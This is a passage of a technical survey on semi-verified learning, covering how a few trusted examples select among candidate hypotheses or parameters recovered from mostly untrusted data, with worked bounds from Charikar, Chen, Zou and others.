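*Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) removes this obstacle and achieves a factor of 3 in time proportional to m·log(m/δ)/ε². The algorithm gives every candidate a weight and uses the weighted median of the candidates' probabilities at each outcome as a common reference. In each round, it draws one verified point and one artificial point, then raises the weights of candidates that appear to lie on the same side of the median as p*. Over many rounds, the medians come within 2·OPT plus a small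 error of p* on average. The algorithm then returns the candidate with the smallest estimated average distance to the medians.

In semi-verified learning, however, verified points are usually harder to obtain than computing time. Zou's algorithm uses 400·⌈ln(3m/δ)⌉/ε² verified points. For 20 candidates at δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 320,000, compared with 1,788 for the minimum distance estimate. A tighter analysis might lower the constant, but for short lists the quadratic rule is the better choice.

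The learner can also do much of the computation before it has any verified points. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič compute the distance between every pair of candidates in advance and sort the pairs by distance. Once the verified points arrive, the algorithm tests the two remaining candidates that are furthest apart, discards the loser, and repeats until one candidate is left. This takes only m − 1 tests for m candidates and keeps the factor of 3.

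### Choosing trained models by average loss

When the candidates are trained models, the usual method is simpler. The learner computes each model's average loss on the verified examples and keeps the model with the lowest average. For a classifier, the loss may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average is the share of wrong answers.

This works well because the true error rate is itself an average over draws from p*, so the learner can estimate it directly. By Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the m models, every measured error rate is within γ of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

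k ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2γ²).

The chosen model's error rate is then at most 2γ above that of the best model. This bound does not multiply the best model's error, unlike the total variation bound, which has a factor of 3. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 335 verified examples for 20 models and 565 for 2,000.

An allowance of 2γ = 0.2 is too coarse for good classifiers. To guarantee a model within two percentage points of the best of 20, the formula requires about 33,000 verified examples, although fewer are enough if the models rarely err or mostly make the same mistakes. A model with a low average loss can still behave badly on inputs missing from the verified examples, such as those that contain a hidden trigger.

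Models that generate data, including language models, are usually judged by a different loss, the log loss, which is −log q(x) for a model q on an example x. The model with the lowest average log loss is the one that gives the verified examples the highest probability, so choosing it is the method of maximum likelihood. This method works if one model on the list is exactly right. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bound of 2·ln(m/δ)/k on the chosen model's squared Hellinger distance from p*. This squared distance is the sum of (√p*(x) − √q(x))² over all outcomes, and its square root is at least as large as the total variation distance. For 20 models and δ = 0.05, about 1,200 verified examples guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1.

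When no candidate is exactly right, a single example can lead log loss to select a much worse candidate. Suppose the true distribution is p* = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and the candidates are a = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and b = (0.02, 0.02, 0.96). Candidate a is 0.01 from p*, and b is 0.95 away. Among 447 verified points, the chance that at least one falls on the third outcome is about 99 per cent. If one does, a's average log loss is infinite, because a gives that outcome probability zero, and b is chosen. The Scheffé test instead compares the share of points on the first two outcomes, about 0.99, with the probabilities a and b give them, 1 and 0.04, and chooses a. Devroye and Lugosi devote a section of their book to the failure of maximum likelihood in choosing a density.

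Language models normally give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, which prevents infinite losses, but a milder form of the problem can remain. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when all the models' probabilities are well behaved, the model with the lowest log loss can have a squared Hellinger distance from p* that is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. Small errors at each token add up over a long sequence, and choosing by log loss can select a model for which they add up badly.

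Average log loss is still the right criterion when the learner wants to minimise log loss, as in data compression. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) makes a related point, that the effect of sequence length depends on the measure of error. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected log loss minus the lowest value any model could achieve, so both measures rank models in the same order. The losses must still be bounded, or at least rarely extreme, for a small verified sample to estimate them well.

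If the aim is to generate text that resembles p* and no model is likely to be exactly right, a Scheffé test is safer and not much more complicated. Aliakbarpour and colleagues note that it's enough to estimate the candidates' probabilities for each Scheffé set, which a learner can do by sampling from the candidates. To compare language models a and b, the learner generates texts from each, scores every text under both models, and counts how often a gives the higher probability. Suppose this happens for 80 per cent of a's own texts, 30 per cent of b's texts and 70 per cent of the verified texts. The verified share is closer to a's, so the test selects a. Generating the texts requires only computing time, and the number of verified texts needed doesn't grow with text length.

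## Can verified examples help when no short list exists?

Choosing from a short list takes few verified examples, but some problems don't readily give a list, because the answers that fit the untrusted data fill a continuous region instead of forming separate clusters. Charikar and colleagues treat this case with a convex optimisation algorithm that uses the untrusted data to shrink the region. For some problems, a single verified example is then enough to choose a good point inside it.

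### Loss functions

In this more general setting, each data point i has a loss function f_i(w), which measures how badly a parameter vector w fits that point. In linear regression, f_i(w) is the squared prediction error. Each f_i must be convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and w must lie in a convex set within distance r of the origin. Let f̄(w) be the average loss over the target distribution p*, and let w* be the vector that minimises it. The goal is to find a w with a small excess loss, f̄(w) − f̄(w*).

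A simple example is finding the direction of the mean μ of the real points. The loss is f_i(w) = −⟨w, x_i⟩, which is low when w points the same way as x_i. The average loss over the real points is −⟨w, μ⟩, and w* is the vector of length r that points towards μ. Minimising the total loss over all the data would fail, because one fake point placed far enough away would determine the answer.

### The quantity S

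The error bounds depend on the good points through a single number, S. The gradient ∇f_i(w) shows how the loss of point i changes as w moves, and it differs from the average gradient ∇f̄(w) by some deviation. Put the deviations of the αn good points side by side as the columns of a matrix. Then

S = max over w of (1/√(αn)) · ‖[∇f_i(w) − ∇f̄(w)] for good i‖_op,

where ‖·‖_op is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the matrix. In other words, S is the largest root-mean-square deviation along any one direction, at the worst choice of w.

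In the direction example, the deviation is μ − x_i. If the real data have standard deviation σ in every direction, S approaches σ as the dataset grows. This holds even when d = 1,000,000 and a typical deviation has length 1,000σ.

This takes a lot of data. When the gradients have tails as light as a Gaussian's, S is O(σ) once αn exceeds d, ignoring logarithmic terms. For d = 1,000,000 and α = 0.01, that means 100 million untrusted points. If we assume only that the standard deviation is at most σ, a few extreme real points can make S larger. Charikar and colleagues prove that at least half of the real points still have S below 5σ, and their analysis can treat the rest as fake.

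### One parameter vector per data point

The algorithm gives every data point its own parameter vector w_i and solves

minimise Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ tr(Y), subject to w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The matrix Y describes an ellipse centred at the origin, and the constraint requires every w_i to lie inside it. When Y is invertible, this means w_iᵀ Y⁻¹ w_i ≤ 1. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, so a ball of radius r has trace dr². The weights c_i all start at 1. The penalty λ is √(8α)·nS/r, so the learner needs values for α, r and S. It can't compute S without knowing which points are good, so it has to assume an upper bound on S.

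Because each point has its own vector, a fake point can affect the good points' vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipse. Without the penalty, each w_i would minimise only its own loss. In the direction example, it would point at its own x_i, which may be mostly noise. Extending the ellipse along an axis adds the same penalty whether one point benefits or a million do, so the penalty favours directions that many points can use.

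The penalty alone doesn't stop an adversary, who can give a point a loss such as 10¹⁰⁰·‖w − v‖² for some distant v. Moving that point's vector to v reduces the loss so much that the program will stretch the ellipse to reach v.

### Removing points that lack support

A real point should resemble many others, so vectors that suit those others should suit it fairly well too. The algorithm tests this after each solution. Let ŵ_i be the vector the program found for point i. The algorithm computes a comparison vector w̃_i, which minimises f_i among all weighted averages of ŵ_1, …, ŵ_n in which no weight exceeds 2/(αn). Such an average must draw on at least αn/2 points, which is half a million when there are 100 million points and α = 0.01.

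The difference z_i = f_i(w̃_i) − f_i(ŵ_i) is the extra loss that point i suffers when it has to rely on the vectors of many points. As Charikar and colleagues set out the update, the new weight is

c_i′ = c_i · (z_max − z_i)/z_max,

where z_max is the largest z among points that still have weight. A point with z_i = 0 keeps all its weight, one at half of z_max loses half, and the point at z_max drops out. The algorithm then solves the program again with the new weights. It stops when tr(Y) ≤ 6r²/α. Every round removes at least one point, so it does stop.

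The good points also lose weight, but at most half of it in total. The comparison vectors always fit inside an ellipse of trace 2r²/α. The program therefore returns a much larger ellipse only if some points gain a lot from it, and those points then have large z values. S limits how much the good points can gain in total. Charikar and colleagues prove that whenever the trace is above 6r²/α, the good points account for at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed in that round. The total weight starts at n, so over all rounds the good points lose at most αn/2 of their initial αn.

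An adversary can still stretch the ellipse in false directions, but each direction requires many fake points. The stable-set argument limited the list to 2/α candidates for much the same reason. Charikar and colleagues describe the ellipse as implicitly representing the means of all those stable sets along its longest axes.

### What the untrusted data guarantee

Their Theorem 2.2 states that the untrusted data alone give an ellipse with trace O(r²/α) that contains some w with

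f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ O(Sr/√α).

The proof gives a constant of 6 for the trace and 18 for the excess loss. The good w is the weighted average of the good points' vectors ŵ_i. The learner can't compute this average because the good points aren't marked in the data.

The 18 comes from adding three bounds on the excess loss over the good points. Extending the ellipse to include w* would add at most λr², or √(8α)·nSr, to the objective, so the good points' own vectors can be worse than w* by at most that much in total. Replacing those vectors with their average adds at most αnS(√tr(Y) + r), which is (√(6α) + α)·nSr at the stopping point. Replacing the sampled losses with the average over p* adds at most 2αnSr. The three bounds total less than 9√α·nSr, and dividing by the good points' remaining weight, which is at least αn/2, gives a bound of 18Sr/√α.

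For α = 0.01 and d = 1,000,000, the ellipse has a trace of at most 600r², compared with 1,000,000r² for the ball. For example, the ellipse could extend a distance r in 600 perpendicular directions and have no width in the others.

The bound on the loss is useful only if it is smaller than the improvement of w* over a trivial choice. In the direction example, w* improves on w = 0 by r‖μ‖, so the bound is useful only if ‖μ‖ is more than 18σ/√α, which is 180σ for α = 0.01. A mean this large is possible in high dimension. If each of a million coordinates has a mean of σ/2, then ‖μ‖ is 500σ.

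The bound also works well for a long questionnaire with d independent yes-or-no answers, where each answer is yes with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Here S is bounded by a constant and r grows as √d, so the total excess loss is O(√(d/α)). The average excess loss per answer is O(1/√(αd)), or about 0.01 for the same α and d, ignoring the constant.

The running time is polynomial in n and d, but Y has d² entries, which is a trillion when d is a million, so nobody would carry out the computation in this form. These figures only illustrate the statistical gain.

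### Why clustering needs strong convexity

The learner can extract a list from the ellipse if the losses are κ-strongly convex, which means that each one curves upwards by at least (κ/2)·distance² in every direction. A vector with excess loss e is then within √(2e/κ) of w*. Charikar and colleagues use this curvature to show that the distance from ŵ_i to w* is much smaller than r for nearly all the good points.

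The learner can therefore cluster the vectors and rerun the algorithm inside each cluster, where the bound Sr/√α is smaller because r is smaller. Repeating this halves the radius each time. A single clustering might split the good points, so the algorithm tries many random partitions and, for each data point, keeps a vector that is close to those from at least half of the partitions. For mean estimation, the first run bounds the squared error by O(σ‖μ‖/√α), and repetition reduces this to about σ²/α. If ‖μ‖ = 500σ and α = 0.01, the error falls from about 71σ to about 10σ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The centres of the final clusters form the list of O(1/α) candidates.

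In the direction example κ is 0, so the argument fails. Two vectors can each have a component of 0.7r along μ and another of 0.7r perpendicular to it, with the perpendicular components pointing in opposite directions. These vectors have the same average loss but are 1.4r apart. A low loss therefore doesn't force the good points' vectors to be close together, and the learner may find no cluster to use.

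Linear regression has the same difficulty. The squared error on one example changes only when w moves along that example's input vector, so it is flat in the other d − 1 directions. This flatness doesn't rule out a short list. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) describes later algorithms that produce lists for linear regression using the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a more powerful family of convex programs.

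### Choosing with one verified point

Without a list, the learner can use a verified example directly, by choosing the vector ŵ in the ellipse that minimises the loss on it. Lemma 2.4 of Charikar and colleagues covers losses of the form f(w) = φ(⟨w, x⟩), where φ never changes faster than its argument. It also requires that the q-th moment of the real data be bounded by σ_q in every direction, for some q ≥ 2. Given one verified x, the excess loss of ŵ is then less than

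C·(S + tσ_q)·r/√α

except with probability at most t^(−q), where C is a constant. If the learner can bound only the variance (q = 2), it must take t = 10 for a failure probability of 1 per cent. With a bound on fourth moments, t = 3.2 is enough.

One noisy example can be enough because restricting w to the ellipse limits how much the noise can affect the loss. In the direction example, the verified point is x = μ + e, where e is noise, and its loss at w differs from the average loss by ⟨w, e⟩. If w can be anywhere in the ball, this difference can be as large as r‖e‖, or about σr√d. Inside the ellipse, the largest difference is √(eᵀYe). Its mean square is at most σ²·tr(Y), so the largest difference is typically O(σr/√α).

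The ellipse thus replaces a factor of √d with 1/√α. For d = 1,000,000 and α = 0.01, the factor falls from 1,000 to 10. The gain is smaller once the constants from the proof are included. In the direction example, the excess loss is then typically at most about 230σr with the ellipse, while the bound for the ball is about 2,000σr.

A learner without the untrusted data could average k verified points to reduce the noise from √d to √d/√k. Reducing it from 1,000 to 10 would take αd = 10,000 verified points. The advantage of using the untrusted data disappears when αd is below 1. For example, with α = 0.01 and d = 50, √d is only 7.1, and the ellipse doesn't improve on it.

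Charikar and colleagues leave open whether 1/√α is the best possible factor. For the related problem of separating clusters, Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, achieve a smaller factor by using more information about the shape of the data. With suitable bounds on eighth moments, the distance they require between clusters grows as 1/α^(1/4), so for α = 0.01 the factor is 3.2 instead of 10. Their algorithm takes longer to run because the exponent of its polynomial running time grows with the order of the moments.

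The verified point has to be independent of the ellipse, as it had to be independent of the list. An adversary who had seen the verified point could try to stretch the ellipse along e, where the noise is 1,000σ rather than σ.

A single verified example is also enough for density estimation in exponential families, a class of distributions that includes Gaussians with a known spread. The estimate's expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best distribution in the family is O(σr/√α), where σ now bounds the spread of the statistics that define the family.

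These results also show that a short list can exist where clustering fails to find one. A learner with no verified examples can treat random untrusted points as verified, and the resulting list stays short if the method needs only one verified example. Charikar and colleagues use this approach to obtain a list of O(log(2/δ)/α) candidates for exponential families. A learner that has a verified example doesn't need the list or the additional verified examples required to choose from it.

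### Linear classification

Charikar and colleagues point out a common problem for which their bound is useless. Suppose the inputs x are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a plane through the origin separates the inputs whose correct label y is +1 from those whose correct label is −1. The learner uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Here S is O(1) and r is probably O(1) too, so the bound on the excess loss is O(1/√α). But w = 0, which gives each label a probability of one half for every input, has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Since the loss is never negative, the excess loss of w = 0 is at most 0.69, and for small α the bound is much larger than that.

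Changing r doesn't help. From w = 0, the average loss falls by at most 0.4 per unit of distance, so w* improves on w = 0 by at most 0.4r. S is at least about 0.5, so for α = 0.01, Sr/√α is at least about 5r, even before multiplying by 18. In the direction example, the possible improvement r‖μ‖ could grow with the dimension while S stayed the same. The possible improvement can't grow that way here, because the average gradient at w = 0 has length 0.4 in any dimension.

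A verified example doesn't fix the bound either. The logistic loss has the form that Lemma 2.4 requires, with yx in place of x, but the lemma's bound includes the same term Sr/√α. The algorithm might do better on particular data than the bound guarantees. Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that learning such a classifier is NP-hard for any α below 1, so a general solution faces computational obstacles too.

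Linear classification becomes possible with a different kind of access to the data. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, assume that only the labels can be wrong, that many workers label each item, and that the learner can ask a trusted source about items of its choice. Suppose 80 per cent of the workers are adversarial and the rest err at most 1 per cent of the time. At most 80.2 per cent of the workers can then be wrong about an item, so any answer with more support than that is right. If neither answer has that much support, the learner can ask the trusted source and dismiss everyone who answered wrongly. Whichever side is wrong, this removes at least 19.8 per cent of the workers, but few of the reliable ones. Zeng and Shen prove that the learner can reach any desired error rate, and that the number of trusted answers it needs depends on α but not on the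 size of the dataset. Their method makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, but it doesn't work on a dataset with only one label per item.

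## How few verified examples suffice, and how accurate is the answer?

Very few verified examples are needed if a large error is acceptable. For example, four were enough to choose from a list of 20 candidates with a guaranteed error of at most 10 standard deviations. For errors below one standard deviation, the number depends mainly on whether the algorithm is given the covariance of the target distribution, which describes how widely the real data spread in each direction. The number need not grow with the dimension d if the covariance is given, but can grow in proportion to d otherwise.

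### Replacing verified points with guesses

A learner without verified points can still use a method that needs k of them, by running it on random draws of k untrusted points. This produces a list of about (1/α)^k candidates. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, the chance that all three points in a draw are reliable is one in a thousand. The chance of getting at least one such draw is 63 per cent in 1,000 draws and 99 per cent in 4,600.

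Guessing the verified points gives a longer list of candidates than the one those points can select from. Choosing from ten candidates takes about ln 10 = 2.3 verified points, ignoring constants, but guessing 2.3 points at α = 0.1 gives a list of about 200 candidates.

Guessing the verified points is most useful for proving lower bounds on how many are needed. If every valid list for a problem must be long, no method can solve that problem with very few verified points, because a learner could otherwise guess those points and produce a list shorter than the minimum.

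### A lower bound when the covariance is unknown

Charikar and colleagues use this argument for the mean of a Gaussian whose covariance the learner knows only up to an upper bound Σ₀. Let σ_j be the standard deviation that Σ₀ allows in its j-th widest direction, and let

t = log(1/α)/√(1 + log(1/α)).

With natural logarithms, t is 0.90 for α = 1/4 and 1.27 for α = 0.1. Charikar and colleagues prove that in some cases, with probability at least one half, none of the means in a list of 2^(j−1) candidates is within tσ_j/4 of the true mean, no matter how much untrusted data is available.

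In the proof, the adversary makes the untrusted data as a whole look like a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ₀. A smaller Gaussian with a different mean can fit under this curve. For example, if the large curve has a standard deviation of 1 and α = 1/4, a curve with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.65, scaled down to a quarter of the total, fits entirely underneath. The real data could be that smaller curve, with the adversary's points making up the rest.

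The same trick works in every direction, so the true mean could be anywhere in a j-dimensional ball of radius tσ_j. Each candidate is within tσ_j/4 of at most 1/4^j of the ball's volume. Even with 2^(j−1) candidates, almost all of the ball is farther than tσ_j/4 from every candidate.

Now suppose that a method with k verified points achieves an error below tσ_j/4 at least half the time. If the learner guesses the k points, each guess produces a good candidate with probability at least α^k/2. After 2/α^k guesses, the list contains a good candidate with a probability of more than 63 per cent. A list that succeeds so often must have more than 2^(j−1) entries, so 2/α^k is larger than 2^(j−1), and therefore

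k ≥ (j − 2)/log₂(1/α).

For j = 100 and α = 1/4, this means an error below 0.22σ_j requires at least 49 verified points. The volume argument rules out even lists of almost 4^j/2 entries, and using that figure raises the bound to about 99.

The formula gives fewer verified points as α falls, even though the adversary can then corrupt more of the data. At α = 0.01 and j = 100, it gives only 15. But a learner that wants an error below 0.22σ_j still needs at least 49, because an adversary that controls 99 per cent of the data can choose to leave a quarter of the dataset genuine.

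If the real data may have a standard deviation of σ in every direction, the bound applies with j = d. For d = 10,000 and α = 1/4, an error below 0.22σ requires at least 4,999 verified points. Averaging the verified points alone requires about 200,000 for the same error. The untrusted data might therefore reduce the number of verified points needed by a large factor, but that number still grows in proportion to d.

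Charikar and colleagues point out that nearly the same proof applies to finding the direction of the mean. For this problem, one verified point is enough for an excess loss of order σr/√α, but reducing the excess loss below tσ_j·r/4 takes a number of verified points proportional to j/log₂(1/α).

### High-accuracy lists when the covariance is known

Chen and colleagues study a Gaussian that the learner knows to have identity covariance, meaning a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations. They prove that a list of length

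L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

is enough to include a mean within any chosen distance ε of the true one. The length does not depend on d. Selecting from the list by comparing candidates in pairs takes on the order of (log L)/ε² verified points, so the total is about

k ≈ log²(1/α)/ε⁴,

in any dimension. Put the other way round, k verified points give an error of about √log(1/α)/k^(1/4). With α = 0.1 and 100 verified points, that is about 0.5, ignoring constants. Averaging 100 verified points in 10,000 dimensions leaves an error of about 10.

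Earlier list-decoding algorithms could not reach this accuracy. Roughly speaking, they searched for a well-behaved set of points that shared at least α²n points with the real data. Such a search cannot distinguish the real data from a lopsided subset containing a fraction α of it. If α is 0.1, for example, the search might return the top tenth of a bell curve, whose average is 1.75 standard deviations above the curve's mean, so the algorithm can't guarantee an error much smaller than that.

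### Why the list has a limited length

Chen and colleagues begin their proof by assuming unlimited untrusted data, so that the learner knows the exact density D of the whole dataset. The real data make up a fraction α of the dataset and follow a Gaussian, so μ can be their mean only if D(x) is at least α times the density of a Gaussian centred at μ, at every point x.

The learner builds its list by repeatedly adding any possible mean that is at least ε from every mean already listed. When it can add no more, every possible mean, including the true one, is within ε of a listed mean. The remaining step is to bound how many means the list can hold.

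Give each listed mean μ_i a cell consisting of all points closer to it than to any other listed mean. Let q_i be the share of the Gaussian centred at μ_i that falls in its own cell. Then D must have at least αq_i of its mass in that cell. The cells don't overlap, and the total mass of D is 1, so

q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L ≤ 1/α.

If the means are very far apart, this immediately bounds the length of the list. At a separation of 10√log(1/α), which is about 15 for α = 0.1, each Gaussian has at least half of its mass in its own cell. The sum is then at least L/2, so L is at most 2/α.

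When the means are close together, most of each Gaussian's mass falls in neighbouring cells. If the sum of the q_i could stay near 1, the inequality would not limit L. The proof therefore has to show that a separation of ε makes the sum grow as the list gets longer.

To do this, Chen and colleagues draw a random vector x from a Gaussian centred at 0. Let A_i be the set of vectors that have a larger inner product with μ_i than with any other listed mean, and let p_i be the probability that x falls in A_i. The p_i add up to 1. If the cell of μ_i is shifted so that μ_i lies at the origin, it contains every point within ε/2 of A_i.

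Widening a set in this way raises its probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space gains the least of all sets with the same probability. If a half-space has a small probability p, widening multiplies it by roughly exp(ε√(2 log(1/p))/2), a factor that grows as p shrinks. With ε = 0.1, the probability of a half-space that starts at one in a million rises by about 30 per cent.

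Suppose for simplicity that every p_i equals 1/L. Then the q_i sum to at least about exp(ε√(2 log L)/2). Since the sum can't exceed 1/α, log L is at most about 2·log²(1/α)/ε².

The argument would fail for some unequal p_i. If they were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a few common sets would account for nearly all the probability, and the sum of the q_i would stay bounded however long the list became. Chen and colleagues rule this out with Sudakov's minoration inequality. It shows that for L means at least ε apart, the expected value of the largest inner product ⟨x, μ_i⟩ is at least proportional to ε√log L, so it grows with L. If the p_i halved from one mean to the next, this expected value would stay below a fixed multiple of the radius of the region that contains the means. The probabilities in a long list must therefore be spread over many means.

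The size of that region also affects the length of the list. Applying the argument once to a ball of radius 10√log(1/α) gives a list whose length has a logarithm of order log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶, or about 28 million for α = ε = 0.1. Chen and colleagues get a much better bound by halving the radius repeatedly. In each round they cover every ball with smaller balls of radius s, and exp(O(log²(1/α)/s²)) of these are enough. The exponent quadruples each round, so the last round accounts for most of the total, which is of order log²(1/α)/ε², or about 530 in the same example.

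### Why the two results agree

Both results concern the mean of a Gaussian, but only one needs more verified points as the dimension d grows. They differ because hiding a narrow Gaussian inside a wider one fails as an attack when the learner knows the true Gaussian's width.

Suppose that the untrusted data look like a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the learner knows the real data also have a standard deviation of 1. If the real mean were μ > 0, the real data's share of the density at x, divided by the density of the whole dataset, would be

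α·exp(μx − μ²/2).

This ratio grows without limit as x increases, so it eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible. For α = 1/4 and μ = 0.9, it exceeds 1 beyond about x = 2. The adversary has to place extra points in the tail to keep this mean possible.

Chen and colleagues use these extra points to prove that their list length is close to the best possible. Their adversary makes half of the dataset a Gaussian centred at 0. It spends the other half on patches in the tails, one for each of many perpendicular directions, so that a mean at distance 2ε in any of those directions is possible. Each patch takes up a fraction of the dataset no larger than about exp(−log²(1/(2α))/(8ε²)). The adversary can therefore afford at least

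½·exp(log²(1/(2α))/(8ε²))

patches, and a valid list needs a separate entry for each one. For α = ε = 0.1, that is about 60 trillion entries.

Two means at distance 2ε from the origin are more than 2ε apart whenever the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, so no candidate can be within ε of both. The number of directions that can be this far apart grows exponentially with d, and 60 trillion of them fit in a few hundred dimensions, whereas 60 trillion perpendicular directions would require 60 trillion dimensions.

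When the covariance is known, the adversary must use some of its data for each additional possible mean, so the amount of data it controls limits the number of means, however large d is. An unknown covariance lets it add means without using more data, and only the dimension limits their number. The table shows the effect on the number of verified points for α = 1/4 and an error of 0.2, taking the largest standard deviation as 1. The last column ignores constants.

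| Dimension d | Averaging verified points alone | Lower bound, covariance unknown | List and selection, identity covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 49 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | 4,999 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 | 499,999 | 1,200 |

Knowing the covariance exactly is a strong assumption for real data. More untrusted data can't replace this knowledge, since the lower bound for an unknown covariance holds no matter how much untrusted data the learner has. The learner could estimate the covariance from verified examples, but without further assumptions this takes at least on the order of d examples, so the number needed again grows with the dimension.

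### The break-even dimension

Even with a known covariance, the list is not always worth having. Averaging the verified points alone takes about d/ε² of them, and selecting from a high-accuracy list takes about log²(1/α)/ε⁴. The two numbers are equal when

d = log²(1/α)/ε².

For α = ε = 0.1, averaging and the list method both need about 53,000 verified points when the dimension is about 530. Averaging needs fewer points below this break-even dimension, but at d = 10,000 it needs a million, while the list method still needs 53,000. A smaller target ε favours averaging, because the break-even dimension rises a hundredfold when ε falls tenfold, reaching about 53,000 at ε = 0.01.

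These figures ignore constants, which could change them greatly. In the proof for the selection step, the final error can be five times that of the best candidate, so a final error of 0.1 requires a list accurate to 0.02. Since k grows as 1/ε⁴, this multiplies the number of verified points by 625, and the factor of 2 in the selection formula raises the multiplier to 1,250. The break-even dimension would then be about 660,000, even if the constant in the list's length were only 1.

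### The cost of an accurate list

Computing the list is the larger obstacle. Chen and colleagues' algorithm requires at least d^(O(log L)) + exp(L) untrusted points. At the break-even point for α = ε = 0.1, L is about 10^230, if the hidden constants are again 1. The term d^(log L) is then about 10^1,444, and exp(L) has roughly 10^230 digits. The running time is d^(O(log L)) plus a term doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/ε², so it is no more practical. Relaxing the target to ε = 1 doesn't help much. With α still at 0.1, the list has only about 200 entries, but exp(L) is about 10^87.

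The algorithm starts from an ordinary list of O(1/α) means, one of which has an error of order √log(1/α), and searches the neighbourhood of each. It has three main steps:

1. It averages certain polynomials of the data, called Hermite polynomials, and randomly removes points that make these averages too large. Almost all the real points survive.
2. It uses the remaining averages to find a subspace that nearly contains the true mean. The dimension of this subspace depends on α and ε but not on d.
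3. It searches a fine grid in the subspace for centres around which some αn of the points, or an equivalent weighting, have nearly the same moments as a Gaussian. It keeps the centres that are far enough apart.

The polynomials go up to degree 200·log²(1/α)/ε², which is about 106,000 for α = ε = 0.1. An average of degree t has d^t entries, so a computer could not store the larger ones. The subspace doesn't help at the break-even point either, because the bound on its dimension is far above 530.

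Chen and colleagues correctly describe the algorithm as fully polynomial when α and ε are fixed constants, but the exponent of d is of order log²(1/α)/ε². The result is important because it proves that a known algorithm can, in principle, achieve an error bound independent of dimension at any accuracy.

Ordinary lists take far less computation to produce. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* gives an algorithm for real data with bounded covariance that achieves nearly the best possible error for such lists. Its running time is close to that of principal component analysis, a routine computation that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. A learner can therefore realistically obtain a coarse answer with a handful of verified points, or a fine one by averaging about d/ε² of them. High-accuracy lists would give a fine answer with fewer verified points, but the algorithm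 that produces them requires too much computation to run.

### Could fewer verified points be enough?

Chaudhuri and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the best rates for semi-verified learning in high dimension were still unknown. Their upper bound for data with mixed corruption rates grows with the dimension d, even in cases where the error need not depend on d.

Two 2026 papers study related problems. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* determines, up to constants, the best possible error when fewer than half of the points are corrupted. If η is the corrupted share and the standard deviation is 1, more data cannot reduce the squared error below about η²·log(e/(1 − 2η)). This expression is about 0.4 at η = 0.4 and 1.2 at η = 0.49, and it grows without limit as η approaches one half. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*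 studies a weaker form of corruption, under which an arbitrarily small error is possible even when most samples are corrupted.

For semi-verified learning with identity covariance and unlimited untrusted data, Chen and colleagues' construction with the tail patches also leads to a lower bound on k. Let N be the number of possible means in that construction. The untrusted data look the same whichever mean is the true one, so the verified points have to identify it. Each verified point gives little information, because Gaussians whose means are only 2ε from the origin overlap almost completely. Measured in natural units, one point gives at most 2ε² of information about which mean is correct, and identifying one of N means reliably takes about log N. (Fano's inequality makes this precise.) The learner therefore needs about

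k ≥ (log N)/(2ε²),

which is of order log²(1/α)/ε⁴, the same as for selecting from the high-accuracy list.

In lower dimensions, fewer directions can be more than 60 degrees apart, so log N is proportional to d. The lower bound on k is then of order d/ε², the same as for averaging. Below the break-even dimension, worst-case untrusted data therefore reduce the number of verified points by at most a constant factor. Combining the two cases, the number of verified points required is of order

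min(d, log²(1/α)/ε²)/ε².

A better selection rule could therefore improve only the constants, but these leave a wide range for the number of verified points needed. For α = ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the lower bound in high dimension is about 1,500 points. The corresponding estimate for list and selection is 53,000 if constants are ignored, and about 66 million with the factor of 1,250 from the selection proof.

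## When should the untrusted data be discarded?

Below the break-even dimension, a learner whose untrusted data is mostly bad does about as well by averaging only its verified points. But untrusted data is often much better, and the learner may have a rough idea of how good it is. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of temperature readings from sensors across a city, where the cheap sensors in people's homes are less reliable than the others. The learner has to decide how unreliable the home readings can be before it should stop using them.

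### The threshold rule

In their model, the learner knows each point's corruption rate λ_i, at least to within a constant factor, perhaps from the past performance of its source. The adversary may choose the fake values after seeing the genuine draws.

The rule is to keep only the points with a rate of at most t and treat them all alike. The best threshold t minimises

D/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of points kept. D is 1 if p* lies inside a ball of known radius, and d if p* is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The first term is the sampling error, which falls as the learner keeps more points. The second is the damage that the fakes among them can do. The minimum gives the squared error up to a constant factor (in units of r² for a ball of radius r).

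In the bounded case, the learner averages the points it keeps. An average of N genuine points has a squared error of at most r²/N. Each fake point can be at most 2r from the true mean, so if fakes make up a share t of the points, they shift the average by at most 2rt.

A Gaussian has no such limit, so Chaudhuri and colleagues use the Tukey median instead of the average. The depth of a location is the smallest number of data points on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the location with the greatest depth. Every plane through the true mean has about half of the genuine points on each side. For a location far from the mean, some plane has few genuine points beyond it, and the fake points can raise that count by at most the total number of fakes.

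### A hundred clean points and a million doubtful ones

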